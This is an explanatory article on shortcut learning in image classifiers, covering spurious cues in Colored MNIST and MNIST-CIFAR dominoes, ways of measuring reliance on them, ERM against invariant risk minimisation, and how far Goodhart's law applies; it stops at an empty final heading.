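# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: how simple spurious cues reduce robustness on benchmarks built from MNIST and CIFAR

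## Shortcuts, spurious features and how reliance on them is measured

Shortcut learning is a classifier's tendency to label inputs using an easy cue that happens to go with the right answer, when its designers wanted it to use the property that defines the answer. An image classifier maps a picture's pixels to one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "truck". If most of the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will label most of those pictures correctly but fail on a cow on a beach.

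Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the phenomenon in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and applied the term to failures that earlier work had treated separately, as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. In one of their examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and could predict pneumonia fairly well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

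In their own, much smaller demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when they controlled for position. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Tests on pictures with the same layout cannot distinguish between these rules. Geirhos and colleagues therefore define a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on new images drawn in the same way, but fails on images drawn differently. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images drawn like the training images, and out-of-distribution accuracy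 is accuracy on images where the relation between cue and label has changed.

### Two image collections and a network

Many experiments on shortcuts start from MNIST and CIFAR, two public collections of very small images that are quick to train on and easy to alter. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, each 28 by 28 pixels. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, provide 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They combined two older collections, one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students. The employees' cleaner digits had previously been used for training and the students' for testing, and they mixed the two so that results would not depend on that choice. The digits are easy for machines to classify. A plain linear classifier gets 12% of them wrong, and the better convolutional networks on their list get less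 than 1% wrong.

CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, of which 50,000 are for training. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The photographs are harder to classify than handwritten digits. Krizhevsky's early convolutional network misclassified 18% of the test images, or 11% when its training set also included altered copies of the photographs.

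Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of its input. A widely used type is the residual network, or ResNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed it after finding that extra layers could make an ordinary network worse even on its own training images. They built the network from blocks and added each block's input $x$ to its output $F(x)$, so that the whole block computes $F(x) + x$. Where a block isn't useful, the network then only has to learn an $F$ close to zero. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the ordinary network's error from 27.94% to 28.54%, while the 34-layer ResNet had an error of 25.03%. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are versions with 18 and 50 layers. He and colleagues call the added paths "shortcut connections",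 a term unrelated to shortcut learning.

### What training minimises

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let $w$ stand for the network's weights, $f_w(x_i)$ for its output on training image $x_i$, and $y_i$ for that image's label. A loss function $\ell$ gives a large number when the output is far from the label. ERM looks for the weights that make the average loss over the $n$ training images as small as possible:

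$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f_w(x_i))$$

Nobody can solve this directly for a large network, so an optimiser approaches a solution in many small steps. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step draws a random batch of $b$ images, computes how the batch's average loss would change with each weight (the gradient), and moves every weight a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla_w \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \ell(y_i, f_w(x_i))$$

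The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If $\eta = 0.1$ and a weight's gradient is 2, the weight falls by 0.2. Other optimisers, such as Adam and Muon, compute different updates from the same gradients.

Neither formula distinguishes object pixels from background pixels. Suppose that every 0 in the training set is red and every 1 is green. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape then both give zero training error, so the ERM objective does not favour either rule. Which one the model learns depends on the rest of the training setup, including the architecture, the starting weights, and the optimiser and its settings. These usually favour the easier rule, a tendency called simplicity bias, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) examine in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*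 (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a sufficiently frequent and strong cue is learned faster than the intended feature early in training.

### Core and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, state the distinction in terms of probabilities. Split the image into two parts, $x = (x_{core}, x_{spurious})$. The core feature is related to the label $y$ in the same way in training and in testing, and the spurious feature is not:

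$$P_{train}(x_{core} \mid y) = P_{test}(x_{core} \mid y)$$

$$P_{train}(x_{spurious} \mid y) \neq P_{test}(x_{spurious} \mid y)$$

In Colored MNIST, for instance, the core feature is the shape of the digit and the spurious feature is a colour that experimenters have added to it. Colour and shape share the same pixels, so outlining the object may not separate core features from spurious ones. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the chosen test distribution, so it cannot be determined from the training images alone. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". Colour is irrelevant to reading digits, for example, but it matters when sorting ripe tomatoes from green ones.

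A training image is bias-aligned if its cue agrees with its label and bias-conflicting if the cue points to a different label. The share of bias-conflicting images matters because they are the only training images that a model relying on the cue gets wrong. Barsbey and colleagues set this share at 2.5% for their Colored MNIST and at 10% for some harder datasets. A large network can still memorise these few exceptions and use the cue for the rest.

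### Six measurements on 100 images

The usual measurements are easy to compare on an invented test set of 100 digits, sampled in the same way as the training images: 48 red zeros, 2 green zeros, 47 green ones and 3 red ones. The colour model labels every red digit "zero" and every green digit "one". The shape model does not use colour, and misclassifies three of the red zeros and two of the green ones.

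| Measurement | Colour model | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 94% |
| Flipped-cue accuracy | 5% | 95% |
| Cue-randomised accuracy | about 50% | 95% |
| Core-only accuracy | 50% | 95% |
| Decoded accuracy | 50% or much higher | about 95% |

To measure worst-group accuracy, the experimenter sorts the images by label and cue, here into four groups, and reports the lowest group accuracy. The colour model gets every red zero and green one right and every green zero and red one wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. Its average accuracy is still 95%, because the two groups it gets wrong contain only five images. The average depends heavily on the group weights. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) follows the common practice of weighting groups by their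 size in the training data. With equal weights, the colour model would average 50%.

Real networks come close to this. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50 by ERM for a few epochs (passes through the training images), and it reached 93.8% accuracy on average but 6.7% in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy can be very noisy because it is measured on few images. With two green zeros, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

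Flipped-cue accuracy is the accuracy measured after reversing the cue. Swapping red and green in all 100 images turns the 95 aligned images into conflicting ones, so the colour model scores 5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score below chance means that the network is still using information from the image, but that information now predicts the wrong class. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reverses a cue in this way, using a small coloured patch in the corner of MNIST images.

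Shuffling the colours among the 100 images randomises the cue, so that colour carries no information about the digit. The colour model's accuracy then drops to about 50%. Shah and colleagues define this measure formally, along with a second one in which they shuffle the core feature and leave the cue alone. If accuracy falls to 50% when the cue is random and stays the same when the core feature is random, the network relies exclusively on the cue. They also check that the network's raw output scores follow the same pattern. Chance accuracy is 50% for two equally common classes and 10% for ten. Barsbey and colleagues apply the same idea in their "unbiased test accuracy", which they measure on a test set where cue and label are independent.

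Most networks fall between the two invented models, and how much they appear to rely on colour depends on the measurement. A network that classified a random 60% of images by colour and the rest perfectly by shape would score 97% on the original images, 70% with random colours and 43% with swapped colours. The last score is below chance even though the network uses shape for 40% of images, so a below-chance score doesn't prove that a network ignores the core feature entirely.

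Measuring core-only accuracy requires removing the cue. In the example, one would turn the digits grey, and the colour model would then give the same answer every time and get half the images right. Vasudeva and colleagues, whose images stack a digit above a photograph, replace the digit with a black area. A network may do badly on these half-black images partly because they are unlike anything in the training set.

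Decoded accuracy measures how well the label can be predicted from what the network computes before its last layer. The last layer of a classifier takes a weighted sum of the values that the earlier layers produce. The experimenter freezes the earlier layers, retrains only the last one on images where cue and label are unrelated, and tests the resulting network. If the earlier layers of the colour model encoded only colour, the retrained network would score about 50%. If they also encoded shape, it could do much better. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a network with SGD on their stacked images and found that its worst-group accuracy rose from 0.81% to 71.04% after they retrained its last layer. The earlier layers already encoded most of what the network needed to recognise the photograph, but the original last layer hardly used it. Decoded accuracy is not a substitute for the other measurements,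 because it describes the network after retraining, and the retraining requires data in which somebody has already balanced the cue.

### Goodhart's law and how far it applies

A model that scores 95% on its test but 0% in one group looks like a case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal $G$ and its proxy $M$ collapse, and distinguishes four variants.

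In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, so selecting the cases with the highest $M$ also selects for high noise. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected $G$ of a selected case is half its $M$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, selection pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that works well in a breeze but reads too low in storms is a poor guide to storm damage.

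Causal Goodhart effects occur when an intervention raises a metric without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the metric but does not change how much they have learned. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a machine learning example, in which a model that scores answers may give higher scores to longer ones because informative answers tend to be long. Optimising for that score then produces longer answers that are no better. In adversarial Goodhart effects, another agent exploits the metric for its own ends. People in colonial India, for example, are said to have bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

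For an image classifier, the proxy $M$ is accuracy on the training data and the goal $G$ is accuracy when the cues change. Geirhos and colleagues similarly consider benchmarks useful only as long as they are good proxies for the ability of interest. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) make shortcut learning part of a more general argument. A finite training set can contain spurious correlations, so the loss that training minimises differs from the loss the developer cares about, and they argue that strong optimisation can turn this difference into a Goodhart failure. However, enlarging the training set would not remove a planted colour cue if the new digits were tinted in the same way.

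The mapping to Goodhart's law is loose because Goodhart described a regularity that collapses when somebody uses it for control, whereas the link between red and zero breaks because an experimenter recolours the test images. It would break even if nobody had ever trained a network on the digits. The extremal variant is the closest match because it also involves a region where an old relationship fails, but in that variant the selection itself moves the system into that region. The adversarial variant fits only where someone plants a cue in order to exploit it later. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match Goodhart's original discussion, and a critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that the regressional variant has much to do with the original law. Accuracy below chance can also be compared with what *On Goodhart's law, with an application to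 value alignment* (2024) calls the strong form of the law, where goal and proxy become negatively correlated among the highest values of the proxy. That result depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong, but accuracy on the recoloured digits is below chance because the experimenter chose to swap the colours.

Sagawa and colleagues compared short and full training on three datasets, and full training raised worst-group accuracy on two and barely changed it on the third. This is evidence against optimisation pressure as the cause of the damage, because longer training on the proxy should then have lowered worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, ERM networks trained briefly reached 86.2% average accuracy on the training images but 6.7% in the worst test group. Networks trained until they fitted every training image reached 60.0% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 25.0% to 41.1%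 on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled by hair colour, and went from 66.0% to 65.7% on a language task. The pattern may not be general, since there were only three datasets and the networks had already been trained on other data. Changing the proxy had a larger effect than training longer. When Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, and again stopped early, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.0%.

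## Colored MNIST: when colour predicts the label better than the digit

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the two-colour version of Colored MNIST. Some later experiments use a ten-colour version. The paper used the dataset to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method that discourages reliance on cues whose reliability varies. Colour is an easy cue in this dataset, and it also predicts the training labels better than the digit does.

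The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. Arjovsky and colleagues first label each image 0 for a low digit or 1 for a high one, then flip that label with a probability of 25%. They treat the resulting labels as correct in both training and testing. Next, they colour each image red if its resulting label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with probability $p$. The training images come in two sets, called environments, with $p = 0.2$ in the first and $p = 0.1$ in the second. In the test environment $p = 0.9$, so most images there have the colour normally given to the other label.

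In training, a handwritten 7 whose label has been flipped from 1 to 0 will usually be green, matching its final label, although most other 7s are red. Colour therefore gives information about the flips that the digit's shape does not. A classifier that uses only shape will be right on at most 75% of new images on average, however well it recognises the digits.

### Colour against shape on 10,000 images

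Suppose that 10,000 training images are split equally between the two environments. Colour matches the final label in 80% of the images from one environment and 90% from the other, or 85% overall. The label flips and colour swaps are independent, so multiplying their probabilities by the number of images gives the expected count of each kind. In the table, a clue is "right" if it points to the final label.

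| Shape | Colour | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 6,375 | 750 |
| Right | Wrong | 1,125 | 6,750 |
| Wrong | Right | 2,125 | 250 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 375 | 2,250 |

Shape predicts the label correctly for 7,500 of the training images, and colour does so for 8,500. The two predictions differ on 3,250 images, and colour is correct for 2,125 of these, or 65%. Since colour is more often correct when the two differ, and either gives the same label when they agree, the best possible classifier for these data labels every image by its colour. It scores 85% on new images like the training ones and 10% on the test images.

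Log-odds give the same answer. The two labels are about equally common, and the clues are independent once the label is known, so their log-odds add up:

$$\text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} \approx 1.10 \qquad \text{colour: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73$$

For a red 3, colour contributes log-odds of 1.73 in favour of label 1 and shape contributes 1.10 against it, which leaves about 0.6 in favour. Shape therefore can't reverse the decision, but it changes how confident the classifier should be, from 94% when the cues agree to 65% when they conflict.

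Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reach the same conclusion by reducing each image to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour. The predictor with the lowest squared loss on their training environments follows colour and is wrong 90% of the time at test time. Its test loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

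### What the trained networks did

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. The first two rows below are the calculated limits.

| Rule or model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

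The ERM network is slightly more accurate than the colour rule on both sets. No rule can average more than 85% on new images from the training environments, so the extra training accuracy probably comes from memorising individual images, including some whose colour predicts the wrong label. On the test images, the network must sometimes follow shape over colour. Colour outweighs shape by only about 0.6 in log-odds, so a fairly small error in how the network weighs the two can reverse its prediction.

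A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. A network that followed shape instead of colour on every conflicting test image would gain 6,500 correct answers in 10,000. If it did so on a share $q$ of them, it would score $10\% + 65\% \times q$, and 17.1% corresponds to a $q$ of about 11%. The same behaviour would lower its accuracy on new images from the training environments by about one point, to roughly 84%. Memorisation would then account for about 3.5 points of the 87.4%. The greyscale model stayed below its 75% ceiling in training, so the amount of memorisation may depend on the settings.

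ERM networks also learn more about shape than their test accuracy suggests. *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) repeated the experiment with the original code and got 86.4% accuracy in training and 14.0% at test. When the colour was removed from the test images, the ERM networks scored 71.0%, higher than the 66.1% of the IRM networks. They could classify the digits by shape quite well, but colour usually outweighed shape when both were present. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) found that the features of an ERM network form two clusters by colour, and concluded that the network relies almost exclusively on colour. That describes its decisions well, but the two clusters don't rule out that the network also encodes shape.

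### An objective that favours colour

In terms of Goodhart's law, ERM optimised the proxy, as it was designed to. A perfect optimiser with unlimited training images would learn the colour rule and score 10% at test, so the real networks scored 17.1% because of imperfect optimisation or limited data. The failure comes from the data, where colour follows the noisy label, and from the objective, which averages over the two environments and does not use the fact that colour is more reliable in one than in the other.

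For the same reason, we can learn little about simplicity bias from this dataset. The training objective favours colour over shape here, whereas it favours neither in the example of red zeros and green ones.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested a variant without label noise. It kept every digit's true label and selected images so that colour matched the label for 90% of images in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Shape therefore predicted the label better than colour did during training, and more data greatly reduced ERM's test error, from 47% with 1,000 training images to 8% with 60,000. In the original version, its error was 72% even with 60,000 images.

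The training objective can favour a spurious feature even when that feature adds no information about the label beyond the core feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study data in which the label depends only on the core feature and noise, while the spurious feature is correlated with the core feature. They fit a model by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. To measure how much the model relies on the spurious feature, they replace an input's core feature with an unrelated one and compute the covariance $\mathcal{C}$ between the model's output and the original label. If the model ignores the spurious feature, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero.

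Without the penalty, $\mathcal{C}$ is zero on average, but the penalty changes this. For example, suppose one core feature and one spurious feature each have variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The label equals the core feature plus noise, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. With unlimited data and $\lambda = 0.2$, ridge regression gives weights of 0.7 and 0.2. Because the penalty squares the weights, it is larger for one large weight than for two smaller ones with the same sum, so ridge regression shifts some weight to the correlated spurious feature. The covariance $\mathcal{C}$ is then $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$.

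When data are limited, a moderate penalty lowers the in-distribution test loss because it keeps the model from fitting noise. Bombari and Mondelli prove, for Gaussian data with enough samples and uncorrelated core components, that the $\lambda$ that minimizes this loss lies where $\mathcal{C}$ is positive and still increasing with $\lambda$. Tuning $\lambda$ on in-distribution validation images therefore produces a model that relies somewhat on the spurious feature. They see a similar pattern on MNIST zeros and ones coloured blue and red. The benefit doesn't carry over to data where the core and spurious features are independent, since the paper's lower bound on the loss there increases with $\mathcal{C}$.

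The proof covers linear regression, and neural networks behave somewhat differently. A two-layer network on the same kind of images still relied on colour when $\lambda$ was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a simplified wide network. They show that even when this network's own penalty is zero, it is nearly equivalent to ridge regression with a positive penalty.

### How IRM penalises the colour rule

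IRM changes the objective by treating the environments separately. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, but colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation $\Phi$ of the image such that a single classifier $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every environment. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is:

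$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

This optimisation problem is hard to solve because each constraint contains a training problem of its own. *Invariant Risk Minimization* therefore replaces the constraints with a penalty for each environment in which $w$ isn't optimal. The penalty uses the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, which is zero when $w$ is optimal and changes smoothly. The distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier is less suitable because, in the paper's example, it jumps at the desired solution.

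A loophole remains, since scaling $\Phi$ down and $w$ up can shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. To close it, Arjovsky and colleagues fix $w$ at the number 1 and let $\Phi$ output the final score itself. The practical version, called IRMv1, is:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The gradient shows whether multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment. With $\lambda = 0$, the training objective is ordinary ERM.

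Suppose a colour rule outputs a score of $+s$ for red and $-s$ for green, and is trained with the logistic loss, which treats scores as log-odds. The best $s$ is $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ in the first environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$ in the second. At the compromise value of 1.73, the rule is 85% confident in both environments, but it is right 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. The gradients are therefore $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.80) \approx 0.087$ and $1.73 \times (0.85 - 0.90) \approx -0.087$, and their squares add up to a penalty of about 0.015. A shape rule with $s = 1.10$ has zero penalty because it is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments.

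Summed over the two environments, the loss is about 0.85 for the colour rule and 1.12 for the shape rule. The colour rule therefore has the lower training objective when $\lambda = 0$, but the shape rule has the lower one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. Like the shape rule, a network that outputs zero for every image has no penalty, but its total loss is higher, at 1.39.

In the experiment, IRM's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. IRM's training data identified the environment each image came from, but not which feature was spurious. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the network was still not perfectly invariant, especially at extreme scores, where there are few images. Their proof that invariance carries over to new environments covers only linear models and requires many more environments than the two that were enough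 here.

### Who chooses the settings

The comparison with ERM was not entirely fair because, according to Kamath and colleagues, the settings for IRM were chosen partly by performance in the test environment, while those for ERM were arbitrary. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) tried 20 random settings for each method and compared ways of choosing among them. When they chose by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, ERM scored 10.0% on the reversed colours and IRM 10.1%. Choosing by accuracy on held-out images from the test environment raised these scores to 30.0% and 65.2%.

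Colour predicts the label as well in held-out training images as in the images used for training, so selecting settings on the held-out images tends to favour those under which IRM behaves like ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes selection on the test environment as the standard for Colored MNIST.

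Small batches may partly explain IRM's poor results in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that they used batches of fewer than 512 images, while the original code used 25,000, and smaller batches make invariance harder to learn. Batch size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ahuja and colleagues reached 67% test accuracy with batches of 512. They chose $\lambda$ using only the training environments, but every value they considered was at least 10,000, so they had already ruled out the settings that resemble ERM.

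Results also depend on when the penalty is increased. In the original schedule, $\lambda$ stays low until epoch 190 and then jumps to a large value, so the network first learns by something close to ERM. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) limits this first phase to 150 epochs because a longer one severely harmed the results. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) reports a related problem on Colored MNIST, where the penalties used by IRM and eight other methods tend to be either too strong to optimise reliably or too weak to work. The schedule is also useful beyond IRM. Ramé and colleagues kept it but replaced the IRM penalty with one on differences in gradient variance between environments, and reached between 69.5% and 73.8% test accuracy.

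### Where the penalty fails

Even with ideal settings and unlimited data, IRMv1 can learn the wrong predictor. Kamath and colleagues show this by flipping only 10% of the labels and letting colour disagree with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape then predicts the label better than colour, and ERM's prediction matches shape whenever the two conflict. In a test environment where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the squared loss is 0.18 for a predictor that uses only shape, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for IRMv1 with an infinitely strong penalty. All three would have the same accuracy because colour affects only their confidence, but IRMv1 relies on colour most, even though it is meant to remove that reliance.

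The failure arises because the penalty measures only whether rescaling all the scores would lower the loss. A predictor that mixes shape and colour in certain proportions can pass this check in both environments, with a lower training loss than a predictor that uses shape alone. It still passes when more environments of the same kind are added. With squared loss, the gradient changes linearly with the share of mismatched colours, so if it is zero for two different shares, it is zero for all of them.

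The failure was less clear in real networks. Kamath and colleagues found that IRM and ERM did about equally well in this setting, and that IRM did much better than ERM on the original Colored MNIST, even with random settings. They also warn that exact invariance is fragile. When they changed the probabilities in three environments by half a percentage point or less, to imitate sampling error, the only predictor that still had zero penalty in all three was the one that always outputs zero.

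IRM's success also depends on how colour varies between the environments. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) gave each digit two colours of its own, which occurred in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60 in different environments. Neither the original IRM code nor a convolutional variant did better than ERM, although a greyscale baseline worked perfectly. This would be expected from the definition of invariance, because each colour belonged to only one digit and so predicted the label perfectly in every training environment, making a colour rule as invariant as a shape rule.

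Ahuja and colleagues compared four colourings. In the noise-free version, IRM did no better than ERM, with errors of 9.6% and 8.2% respectively at 60,000 images. In the original version, IRM reduced the error from 72% to 33%, but with 5,000 images or fewer the two methods did about equally badly. When colour depended on whether the label had been flipped, instead of on the label itself, IRM's error was 45%, better than ERM's 68% but not much better than guessing. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many human-labelled datasets resemble the noise-free version, which would help explain why IRM rarely beats ERM on photographs.

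Newer work hasn't settled the matter. In a variant from *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026), the environments differ only in how often each of four image types occurs, and IRM reaches 74.7% accuracy against 65.0% for ERM. *GRIT* (2025) gives the classifier more direct information by adding 256 pairs of training images, each showing the same digit in both colours. These pairs show the classifier which difference to ignore, but someone has to know that colour is the cue before making them.

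## MNIST-CIFAR dominoes: when an easy digit hides a harder photograph

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so ERM favours a network that relies on colour. Shah and colleagues built a dataset without this incentive, called MNIST-CIFAR, which some later papers call dominoes. Each image has an MNIST digit in its top half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in its bottom half. One class pairs a 0 with an automobile, and the other pairs a 1 with a truck.

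The digit or the photograph alone is enough to tell the classes apart. None of the 50,000 training images has a flipped label or halves that disagree, so ignoring the photograph does not make a network more accurate. The digit becomes spurious only at test time, when an experimenter breaks its link with the label but keeps the photograph's.

### Simplicity as a number of linear pieces

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. Their example features are single numbers. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold at zero separates them. In a $k$-slab feature, the two classes alternate across $k$ bands, so the boundary needs $k-1$ pieces. With three slabs, the negative examples occupy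 the middle band and the positive ones the two outer bands. If each outer band holds half of the positive examples, a single threshold gets at most 75% of all examples right, while two thresholds get all of them right.

Shah and colleagues built synthetic datasets from these features, usually with 50 numbers per example. One dataset has a single linear feature and 49 features with five slabs each. The definition is exact for such data but applies to dominoes only by analogy, with the digit as the linear feature and the photograph as a slab feature. Nobody counted the pieces needed to separate automobiles from trucks. Still, the photographs are clearly harder, because GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, reached 95.4% accuracy on them alone and almost 100% when the digits were present.

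### Randomising one half at a time

Shah and colleagues used their randomisation test to find out which half of the image a network uses, shuffling either the digits or the photographs among the test images. A network that uses only the digits would score 50% with the digits shuffled and 100% with the photographs shuffled.

Accuracy alone might not show a weak influence of the photograph. Suppose a network adds or subtracts 10 points for the digit and 1 point for the photograph, and chooses the class from the sign of the total. With random digits its accuracy is 50%, although its scores still contain some information from the photograph. Shah and colleagues therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the raw scores rank one class above the other. An AUC of 1.0 means every truck image scores higher than every automobile image, and 0.5 means the scores contain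 no information about the class. This network's AUC would be well above 0.5.

Shah and colleagues trained four networks, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, and all reached about 100% accuracy on ordinary test images. Randomising the photographs left the AUC at 1.00 and barely changed the distribution of the scores. Randomising the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53. The results were almost the same with the digits 1 and 4, and with airplanes and ships in place of automobiles and trucks. Shah and colleagues call this simplicity bias "extreme" because the networks relied on the digit alone.

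The stopping rule may have contributed to the network's reliance on the digits. Training ended once the training loss fell below 0.01, or after 500 epochs at most. A network can reach that loss using the digits alone, so training probably stopped before the photographs could have much effect on what it learned.

Newer work has reproduced the main result. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), a network scored 99.85% on dominoes. Its score stayed the same when the photographs were randomised but fell to 48.05% when the digits were. The paper also tests a penalty that favours simpler functions. It fits a polynomial to the network's output along the line between two images and penalises large coefficients on the higher powers. This penalty raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of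 patches, from 87.80% to 90.82%. But on dominoes, the penalised network still relied almost entirely on the digit. A preference for simple functions can therefore improve ordinary accuracy without making a network more robust to a misleading cue.

### A cue that lowers accuracy

The dominoes networks lost no in-distribution accuracy by ignoring the photograph. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where the simple feature predicts the label less accurately than the complex ones. They made the linear feature noisy by placing 10% of the examples at random in the gap between the classes, which limits any rule based on this feature to 95% accuracy. The other 49 features had seven slabs each and predicted the label perfectly.

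Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks on these data with SGD, after searching over 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples drawn from the training distribution, and about 50% when the linear feature was randomized. Without the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached about 100%, so adding the simple feature lowered accuracy by about five points. ERM with unlimited data would have favoured the slabs here, so the training objective can't explain the preference as it did in Colored MNIST. Shah and colleagues showed this only on synthetic data, and they do not rule out that some variant of SGD could avoid it.

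Combining several networks did not help either. The linear feature can give at most 75% accuracy when half of the examples are in the gap, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%. Every network had learned the same noisy feature, so they all misclassified the same examples. But when the features were equally simple, different networks learned different ones, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20 points.

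Adversarial training trains a network on images with small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. On dominoes, it raised accuracy against such changes from about 0% to between 98% and 99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still did not use the photographs. Their supporting table lists accuracies of about 50% when the photographs are randomised, but a network that uses only the digits should score about 100% on that test. The table is probably mislabelled, and these figures most likely come from randomising the digits.

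The evidence on optimisers is also limited. Shah and colleagues compared SGD, Adam and RMSProp (which, like Adam, scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients) on synthetic data. The choice made no difference with any of four common activation functions, the nonlinear functions inside a network. For dominoes, they used only SGD with momentum. Vasudeva and colleagues later used a version of dominoes in which the digit matches the label in only 95% of images, and found that Adam led to better worst-group accuracy than SGD.

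### Why the linear feature is learned first

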